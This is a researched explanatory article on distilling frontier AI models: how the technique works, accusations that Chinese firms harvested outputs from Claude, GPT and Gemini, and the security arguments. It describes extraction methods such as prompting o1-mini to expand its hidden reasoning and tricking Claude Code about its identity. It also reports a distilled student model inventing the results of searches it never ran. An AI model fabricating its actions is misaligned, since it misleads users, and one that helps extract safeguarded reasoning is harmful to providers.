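# Distillation of frontier AI models: commercial misuse or national security threat?

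## How one AI model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Engineers call the model that produces the outputs the teacher and the model trained on them the student. AI companies routinely use the technique to turn large, expensive models into small, cheap ones. It became a political subject in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model and faced accusations of distilling models from the American company OpenAI. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models on an industrial scale. US officials have since described such campaigns as a threat to national security, while critics see ordinary competition or a problem of account fraud. Much of the disagreement concerns what the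 student gains from the teacher, which depends on how the training works.

### Matching probabilities

Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The most accurate systems were often ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose predictions engineers averaged, but an ensemble can cost too much to run for a large number of users. The researchers wanted one small network that performed nearly as well.

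Their solution uses the probabilities a network produces in addition to its answer. A network that labels images computes a score, called a logit, for every possible label, then converts the scores into probabilities. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good network assigns nearly all of the probability to "car", a tiny share to "garbage truck" and a share many times smaller to "carrot". The small probabilities reflect what the network has learned about which things resemble each other, which the label "car" alone doesn't convey.

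The leftovers are normally too small to influence training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$ and $p_i$ is the resulting probability. With invented logits of 10 for car, 4 for truck and −2 for carrot, the probabilities at the usual temperature of 1 are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.0006%. At a temperature of 4 they become 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The ranking is the same, but the smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

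Engineers run the student at the same temperature and adjust it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far it is from the target:

$$L = \alpha T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)}\log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log q_c^{(1)}\big)$$

The $q$ are the student's probabilities, $c$ is the correct label, and the superscripts give the temperature. The left-hand term shrinks as the student's softened probabilities approach the teacher's. The right-hand term is ordinary training on the correct label, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results when they gave it considerably less weight (a high $\alpha$). A higher temperature weakens the teacher's signal, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

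Suppose that, for a picture of a car, the student starts with scores (logits) of 6 for "car" and 2 each for "truck" and "carrot". Training on the correct label pushes both wrong scores down by the same amount. Training on the teacher's softened probabilities pushes the "carrot" score down almost five times as hard as the "truck" score, so the student also learns that a car is more like a truck than like a carrot.

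Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, the teacher, that made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when trained without help, but 74 when it also had to match the teacher's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected its bias against that digit, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A teacher's outputs can therefore convey abilities that nobody would find by reading through the examples. But this student had the teacher's full probabilities, which outsiders rarely get.

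### What an API customer receives

A language model works like the image network but runs repeatedly. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, and starts again. A developer that holds the model can record all those probabilities. Customers usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive answers for a fee per token, and they usually receive only the chosen tokens. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, finds no evidence that distillers are obtaining token probabilities or full hidden reasoning.

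They train on the text instead. The loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Developers use the same formula to train on text that people wrote. Because the teacher picks its tokens more or less in proportion to its own probabilities, the average of this loss over a very large number of answers pulls the student toward those same probabilities. Each answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities would, so the student needs more of them. This is one reason why accusations of distillation count exchanges with a model in the thousands or millions.

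### Three uses of a teacher

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on example prompts and answers. The developer starts with a student model it already has, often an open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. It collects prompts that exercise the skill it wants and sends them to the teacher model. It then discards bad answers and trains the student on the remaining pairs. Bad answers are easy to find in mathematics because a program can compare the final number with the known solution. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its conclusion, because the student can then imitate the method as well as the result. Providers often hide these traces. OpenAI's o1 models, for example, show only a summary. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1,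 describes how researchers worked around this by prompting the smaller o1-mini to expand its own summary. The expanded version is a reconstruction and may not match the hidden steps.

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores each attempt against a rubric, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored better. Developers can also ask the teacher which of two answers is better and train the student on those preferences. Using a teacher as the grader suits work that has no answer key, such as essays or advice. The student learns the teacher's judgement of what is good without having to copy its text. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, grading of this kind was among the uses that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

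A teacher model can also produce training material, such as exercises, code, translations or plans. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives two examples. Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

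The definition becomes less clear at this end of the range. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer that uses a GPT model to create training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text, runs the program on many documents, and trains a new model on the result. The PDF converter is plainly distilled from GPT, but calling the new model distilled stretches the word a long way, because it learned from documents that people wrote and the converter cleaned.

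### The Shanghai Jiao Tong study

*O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) gives an unusually open account of distilling an American model in China. A team largely from Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran two experiments in November 2024, about two months after OpenAI announced o1.

In one experiment, researchers gathered olympiad-level mathematics problems with numerical answers to train Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite the existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps, and trained the Qwen model on these so that it got used to writing at length. Then they trained it on tens of thousands of reasoning chains distilled from OpenAI's o1. The resulting model solved 13 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 12.

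The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Surpassing O1-preview", and the student model did so by one problem, solving 13 to o1-preview's 12. But its teacher, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* points out, was o1-mini, which did much better than the student and solved 21. The published comparison also omits the Qwen model's score before distillation, so readers cannot tell how much of the student's score came from training on OpenAI's text.

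The other experiment does compare a model before and after training. The researchers selected about 5,000 of the distilled answers, favouring those in which the model reconsidered and corrected itself. They translated these into Chinese with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 examples in the two languages, and fine-tuned Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on them. Although all the examples were mathematical, the tests were not limited to mathematics.

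| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J questions | Planning and open-ended help, scored by experts | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| LIMA questions | Planning and open-ended help, scored by experts | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ChineseFactEval, sycophancy | Resisting false premises in a question | 89.70 | 92.65 |
| ChineseFactEval, general | Factual accuracy | 69.08 | 62.65 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Factual accuracy | 47.08 | 45.76 |
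| SimpleQA | Factual accuracy | 10.58 | 10.41 |
| Flames | Safety of answers | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| DiaSafety | Safety of answers | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| WildSafety | Safety of answers | 92.0 | 86.5 |

The student seems to have picked up working habits but no new facts. On everyday questions, three experts preferred its more structured answers, though they marked only 100 of them. Its factual accuracy slipped, partly because it had started describing searches it had not run and making up the results. Its WildSafety score fell by 11 questions out of 200. Huang and colleagues read this as a sign that training data with no explicit safety content can slightly erode a model's safety. That is plausible, but the test is small and another model did the marking.

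### Stolen weights and in-house distillation

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set by training. Someone who steals them has the model itself, with all its abilities, and can run or alter it at will, but the theft requires a break-in or an insider. A distiller never obtains the weights, and Sokhansanj stresses that the teacher remains a black box. The distiller has to supply its own model and the computing power to train it, and ends up with a different model that has learned part of what the prompts drew out of the teacher. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

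A company distilling its own models uses the same training method but has better data, because it can record the original model's full probabilities and reasoning. Hinton and colleagues did this at Google, compressing ten speech-recognition networks into one that kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy from using all ten. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and notes that leading labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to who is distilling its models and how they got access.

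### What the terms forbid

The large American providers all prohibit customers from using their services to build rival models. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit training competing AI models without its approval, as well as reverse engineering or duplicating the service. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses and API users bars the use of output to develop models that compete with its products. It makes exceptions for in-house tools that sort or classify data and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its service. The same agreement bans trading in API keys, bypassing usage limits and using the service from unsupported countries. For individual users, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also prohibit automated extraction of output. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) prohibit developing competing models and separately prohibit attempts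 to extract or replicate a model's weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers ownership of the outputs, but a customer may still have promised not to train a competitor on them. The scope of that promise is unclear because OpenAI's business agreement defines "Output" and "Reverse Engineer" but not "compete". For example, in the Shanghai study, Huang and colleagues added a footnote saying that their distillation was strictly for research, in line with OpenAI's terms. The university does not sell a rival to ChatGPT, but Alibaba, which owns the models it was improving, does. Interconnects calls this a grey area and reports that providers rarely enforced the clause before the recent Chinese cases. Distillation that breaks such terms, or evades a provider's limits on access, is best called unauthorised distillation. The companies' phrase, "distillation attack", favours their side of the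 dispute. Whether a breach is also unlawful is a separate question.

Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* It warns that models trained on Claude's outputs may lose Claude's safety controls and end up in uses the company cannot monitor, and it objects to customers using its investment to build "direct competitors". The dispute is about how much weight each reason deserves. Distillation is a security threat if it gives Chinese developers, and through them the Chinese state, dangerous or strategically important abilities that they would otherwise lack or would reach much later, even if the companies also gain from saying so. If those developers could have reached much the same point through their own research and freely available models, the loss falls mainly on the revenues of a few American firms. Settling the dispute requires establishing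 the counterfactual uplift, which is what an actor can do with distillation beyond what it could have done anyway.

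## What Chinese developers are accused of, and on what evidence

Most of the public information about what Chinese developers did with American models comes from their accusers. To prove unauthorised distillation, an accuser has to establish who sent the requests, that the sender wanted the answers as training data, and that the answers were used to train a model. An American provider can see requests arriving at its servers, but it has to infer their purpose from the wording and pattern of the prompts, and it usually can't see the training.

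### The first accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and suspected DeepSeek was responsible. It declined to give details. OpenAI went further in a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China. Just Security reported that OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting its models' outputs. OpenAI added that most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the account records behind the claim, so outsiders could not check it.

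Google also described a campaign that month in which someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose the model's reasoning. Google did not name a company behind the campaign, and it attributed extraction attempts in general to private firms and researchers around the world, a much wider group than the Chinese developers in the other accusations.

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, accounted for more than 13 million, mostly for coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, accounted for more than 3.4 million, on subjects including coding, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted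 for just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Its prompts dealt with reasoning, grading answers, and rewriting politically sensitive questions so that a model could steer away from censored topics.

The total averages roughly 690 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude heavily could reach that number, so volume alone would probably not have exposed most of the accounts. Anthropic looked for links between them instead. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through metadata, the technical information attached to each request. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. In some cases,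 other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". However, it published only its conclusions and one sample prompt that approximates the real ones. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, but the public cannot repeat any step of the attribution.

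### Washington joins in

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He blamed actors, mostly based in China, who used proxy accounts to avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Collins's *Extraction and distillation* reported that a State Department cable that spring named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and that diplomats were to raise the matter with foreign governments. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February.

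In June Anthropic wrote to the Senate accusing a fourth company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to extract responses from Claude. Anthropic counted 28 million responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, well above the total for the other three companies combined. By September Anthropic's figure was nearly 200 million exchanges, Reuters reported. The totals alone don't show whether the increase since February reflects more distillation, better detection or a longer period of counting.

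The July accusation against Moonshot was more consequential because it concerned a leading product. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and six days later Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". He meant Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and tied the distillation directly to K3's development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* objected at the time that the evidence was missing.

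Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a model of the Fable class or its sibling Mythos, and it was a case of illicit distillation. This is consistent with Kratsios's claim that someone was distilling Fable, but it does not settle whether Fable's outputs could have helped much with a model released as early as K3.

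### The joint advisory

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 8 September 2026 with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies allege that six companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and describe distillation as the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The companies reached the American models partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxy services that resell access and hide who is using it.

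| Accused company and its models | Period | Models distilled | Main skills sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | Since mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
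| MiniMax (M2) | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Reasoning |

At least one of the agencies' lists of models cannot be right as written. It names twelve American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, and eight of the twelve models came out after that, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and four versions of Claude. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, and the agencies may have counted the updates under the original names. That would explain some of the entries, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, after the stated period.

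Moonshot's list also has odd entries, including GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and would be a strange choice of teacher for a campaign that began in mid-2025. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that can be used without a fraudulent account. DeepSeek and Moonshot may well have trained on most of the listed models at some point, but the lists are not a reliable guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one.

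The agencies infer the claim about a "critical core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show effort but not what share of a model's ability came from American models' answers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even several billion tokens from American models would be a small, though possibly valuable, part of the data. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in their progress, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

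The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offer no cost estimate of their own. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Many people misread it as the full cost of building the model.

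The advisory is only partly independent confirmation of what Anthropic had reported. SecureWorld highlights the advisory's account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which Anthropic had described in February. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic had described one such network. Some overlap is natural, since the White House had promised in April to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. But Anthropic's February report covered neither StepFun nor Z.AI, and Anthropic cannot see traffic to GPT-5.5. The advisory's entries on these must rest at least partly on other sources, presumably other providers or the government's own intelligence.

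Further accusations came in late October, when International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relayed reports that both companies had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences.

### How far the evidence identifies a distiller

Account metadata is the best evidence of who sent the requests. A single clue, such as an internet address, could mislead, but shared payments, coordinated timing and a match with named researchers are hard to explain as coincidence. Proxy services make the number of distillation requests less certain. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Unless an investigator separates the two, the total will include ordinary users' conversations.

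Some of the traffic may also be ordinary work by the accused companies' own staff. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its internal software. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so this would break its access rules, but an engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug isn't necessarily collecting training data. Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. Its example is tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. That pattern is good evidence of data collection, though the evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how many of the 16 million exchanges fit it.

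Metadata can also miss distillation altogether, because a developer can buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, identifies this route as much harder to stop than direct collection. The provider's records would lead to the people who had the conversations and not to the developer that trained on them, since the developer would never have sent a request.

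Timing provides supporting evidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A developer that wanted the best available teacher model would switch, but so would a reseller whose software always picks the newest model. The link to MiniMax therefore depends on the metadata. Anthropic also detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If Anthropic had then given a third party a description of the skills it expected that model to suddenly acquire, outsiders could have checked the prediction after the release.

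Models that give the wrong name attract a lot of attention, but they are much weaker evidence. In December 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. Direct training on ChatGPT's answers could cause this, but so could training on the public web, where people have posted many of those answers. DeepSeek gave the second explanation in the version of its R1 paper published in Nature in 2025. The paper says that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the researchers did not deliberately add such material in the last phase of the model's initial training. This does not rule out its use in later training. A correct name proves little either, because a distiller can delete the teacher's name from the data. The agencies write that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into taking itself for a MiniMax product.

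A watermark would be harder to dismiss. At each step the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into halves and makes the model slightly favour one of them. Readers notice nothing, but researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a student trained on such text picks up a detectable trace of the same preference. In the simplest version of the test, the provider collects $N$ tokens from the suspect model, counts the number $g$ that fall in the favoured half, and computes

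$$z = \frac{g - N/2}{\sqrt{N/4}}$$

A model that has never seen the watermark should score close to zero. If 560 of 1,000 tokens fall in the favoured half, $z$ is about 3.8, and a score that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. A neutral laboratory could repeat the test with the provider's key. Rewriting the answers before training weakens the signal, and a positive result would not show whether the student's developer collected the text through fraudulent accounts or found it online. Anthropic did not rely on a watermark for its February attributions. The agencies now advise providers to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, but the aim is to make those answers less useful for training.

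### What Chinese developers have published

Outsiders can check the accused developers' own papers without trusting anybody's account records. In a review that AsiaOne carried on 17 November 2026, Reuters examined more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and concluded that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies have written software to automate the work, and specialist staff prepare the material for training smaller Chinese models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive answer to a difficult question, keep it if it is useful, and train on it repeatedly without going back to the American provider.

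In these documents, researchers state which teacher model they used and which student model they trained, which account metadata can't show. The documents also make it hard to deny that the practice exists. For example, Alibaba's own researchers reported in a paper that the company had used OpenAI's models to train small Qwen models.

But the papers describe distillation on a much smaller scale than the accusations do. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team built its training set from about 5,000 of o1's answers, while Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax alone. The student models in the published examples are mostly small or experimental, and nobody has found a paper in which Moonshot describes training K3 on Fable. A paper would not normally reveal whether its authors used fraudulent accounts. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, in AsiaOne's *Chinese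 military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), concerns military use.

The evidence is strong that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, and fairly strong that several of them collected those outputs in bulk through accounts they were not entitled to use. It is weakest on how much those outputs contributed to any particular flagship model.

### What the Chinese government knew

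The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies allege awareness, not direction, and hedge even that. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory, and treats the government's awareness as an inference.

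Awareness is also easy to show. Newspapers had been reporting accusations against DeepSeek since January 2025, and US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. By September, Beijing was very unlikely to know nothing about it. To show that Beijing directed the distillation, the agencies would need evidence such as an order, funding tied to distilling American models, or officials choosing which skills to extract.

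The Reuters review suggests that the Chinese government encourages distillation in general. The documents promote it as a way to make AI cheap enough for Chinese industry, but they do not instruct companies to distill American models. In January, eight government agencies included support for distillation in a policy package on AI in manufacturing. A factory could follow that policy by distilling a Chinese model into a smaller one that runs on its own machines. Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek used Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions is also weak evidence of state direction. Chinese chatbots have to comply with censorship rules, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to do this whether or not an official asked.

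Beijing could still be at fault for tolerating the practice. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said at Chengdu it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### The denials

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment.

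Moonshot has denied the accusation about K3, and the Chinese government defended the company on 27 July. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson argued that the American accusations and threats of sanctions "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard. The spokesperson claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. The ministry also argued that copying cannot account for Chinese models because they now appear so soon after the leading American ones and, in some cases, perform so well. This argument has some force against the idea that distillation fully explains Chinese models, but much less against the accusation that MiniMax switched to a new teacher model within a day, since a developer with working accounts can start collecting answers as soon as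 a model comes out.

The ministry's complaint about K3 is reasonable because US officials have made a specific public accusation without publishing evidence that others can test. The statement is not convincing as a general denial, given what Alibaba's own researchers have published. Speaking privately in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials instead defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development.

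## The argument that distillation threatens national security

The security case against distillation is about unauthorised distillation by Chinese developers. American officials do not object to distillation as such. In July 2026, while accusing Moonshot of copying Claude Fable, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The case consists of four arguments, about chip controls, safeguards, China's armed forces and the revenue that pays for American research. Supporters often combine them. Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored a bill on the subject, called the practice "economic coercion" and in the next sentence warned of China stealing "transformative cyber capabilities", as Newsday reported. But each argument needs different evidence, and any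 of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

### The White House memorandum

Kratsios set out the government's reasoning in his April memo, National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He named no companies (Defense One, 2026). According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he described two harms. Foreign developers can release products that perform about as well as American ones on selected benchmark tests, at lower cost. They can also remove a model's security protocols and the mechanisms meant to keep it "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

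He conceded that the resulting models do not match the originals' full performance. This barely weakens the commercial complaint, because many customers choose a model by its benchmark scores and price. It probably weakens the security argument more, because a state that wants help with an unfamiliar military or cyber problem needs the model to perform well outside the standard tests, where the copy may fall short.

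Kratsios promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop defensive practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, welcomed the memo and called distillation on this scale "a serious national security threat", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In June, a presidential memorandum on AI in the national security agencies also called for partnerships with companies against "malicious model distillation", according to CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies*. Anthropic, OpenAI and several Washington think tanks have supplied much of the detailed argument.

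### Making up for missing chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China in order to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. The argument that distillation offsets these controls runs as follows, with the premise that carries the most weight in italics:

1. American developers lead largely because they have far more computing power, and export controls help to preserve that lead.
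2. An American model's answers reflect abilities that took a great deal of computing power to create.
3. *A Chinese developer that trains on those answers gains abilities it could not soon have reached with its own chips.*
4. Distillation therefore gives China part of what the export controls are supposed to withhold.

The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, by an author from the Law Reform Institute. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argues that distillation might help close this gap because American hardware produces the training data, which frees the distiller's own scarce chips for other uses. Other Chinese developers can then distill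 the improved Chinese model without access to the American one, so a single successful campaign could benefit a whole industry.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute offered the most direct evidence that distillation keeps Chinese models close to American ones. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) told a House committee that Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent lag. But a steady lag could also come from following published research, or from a steady difference in computing power. Mahmood also conceded that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation accelerates Chinese AI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same testimony that Chinese AI development is "largely founded on" it.

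Anthropic concedes that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and uses this to argue for the chip controls, since restricting chips also restricts distillation. The company worries that policymakers will see rapid Chinese progress, assume that it is home-grown and conclude that the controls have failed. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them and planned their defences badly as a result.

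In most industries, a rival that catches up a few months sooner is a commercial problem. Wildeford and Bearman argue that AI is different because models increasingly help build their successors. A better coding model speeds up research, which produces a better model, so a modest gain from distillation could grow with each generation. This is a good reason to care about small leads, but the leader benefits from the same process and starts with a stronger model, so whether the gap narrows still depends on how much the student gains.

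### Dangerous abilities without safeguards

The argument about safeguards doesn't depend on China catching up. It concerns what anyone could do with a capable model that does not refuse:

1. Frontier models have, or will soon have, skills that could help someone to carry out a serious cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
2. American developers train their models to refuse such requests, and filter many of those that get through.
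3. *Distillation transfers enough of the dangerous skill to matter, and leaves the refusals behind.*
4. The Chinese developer adds weak safeguards of its own, or none, and publishes the model's weights.
5. People whom the American safeguards would have stopped can then get the help they wanted.

A distilled model can easily fail to learn its teacher's refusals. Someone who distills a model for its coding ability keeps the working code and discards the few refusals, so the student has almost none to learn from. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns that distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while having learned "little, if any" of the teacher's safety training.

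It is harder to show that distillation transfers dangerous skills. The teacher's safeguards limit what a distiller can collect, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen produces no such explanation to train on. The danger therefore has to come mainly from general ability, which the student's users then apply to harmful tasks. That is more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The Frontier Model Forum makes a more cautious claim about chemical and biological risks, writing only that scientific reasoning learned through distillation "may have an impact" there.

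*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, interprets OpenAI's February letter to Congress as alleging possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. If distillers succeeded, their training data could contain the material that refusals normally keep out. However, a Bloomberg report on the same letter, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, describes only a general warning that safeguards often disappear when developers copy capabilities.

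Kratsios and Anthropic also differ over intent. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip" security protocols, whereas Anthropic claims that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. Anthropic's version is easier to defend, because a developer can deliberately train a model not to refuse requests whether or not it used distillation. Political bias isn't specific to distillation either. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, but Chinese censorship rules would also apply to a model trained without output from American models.

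Wildeford and Bearman add that the harm could spread to American models. Several AI companies judge whether a release is safe by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models. Once a capable Chinese model with few safeguards is available, an American company can argue that releasing a riskier model adds little danger.

### China's armed forces and security services

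Just Security's author regards military use as the foundation of the case for government action:

1. China's armed forces, intelligence agencies and police use models built by Chinese companies.
2. Distillation makes those models more capable.
3. *The added capability lets these services do something important that they could not otherwise do, or could not do until much later.*
4. Distillation therefore strengthens an adversary of the United States.

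Beijing promotes the transfer of civilian technology to the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion. CNAS points to a Chinese military unit that is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan and has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. CNAS also fears that Chinese models will match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5. Chinese state hackers who have already broken into American infrastructure could then work faster and be harder to detect.

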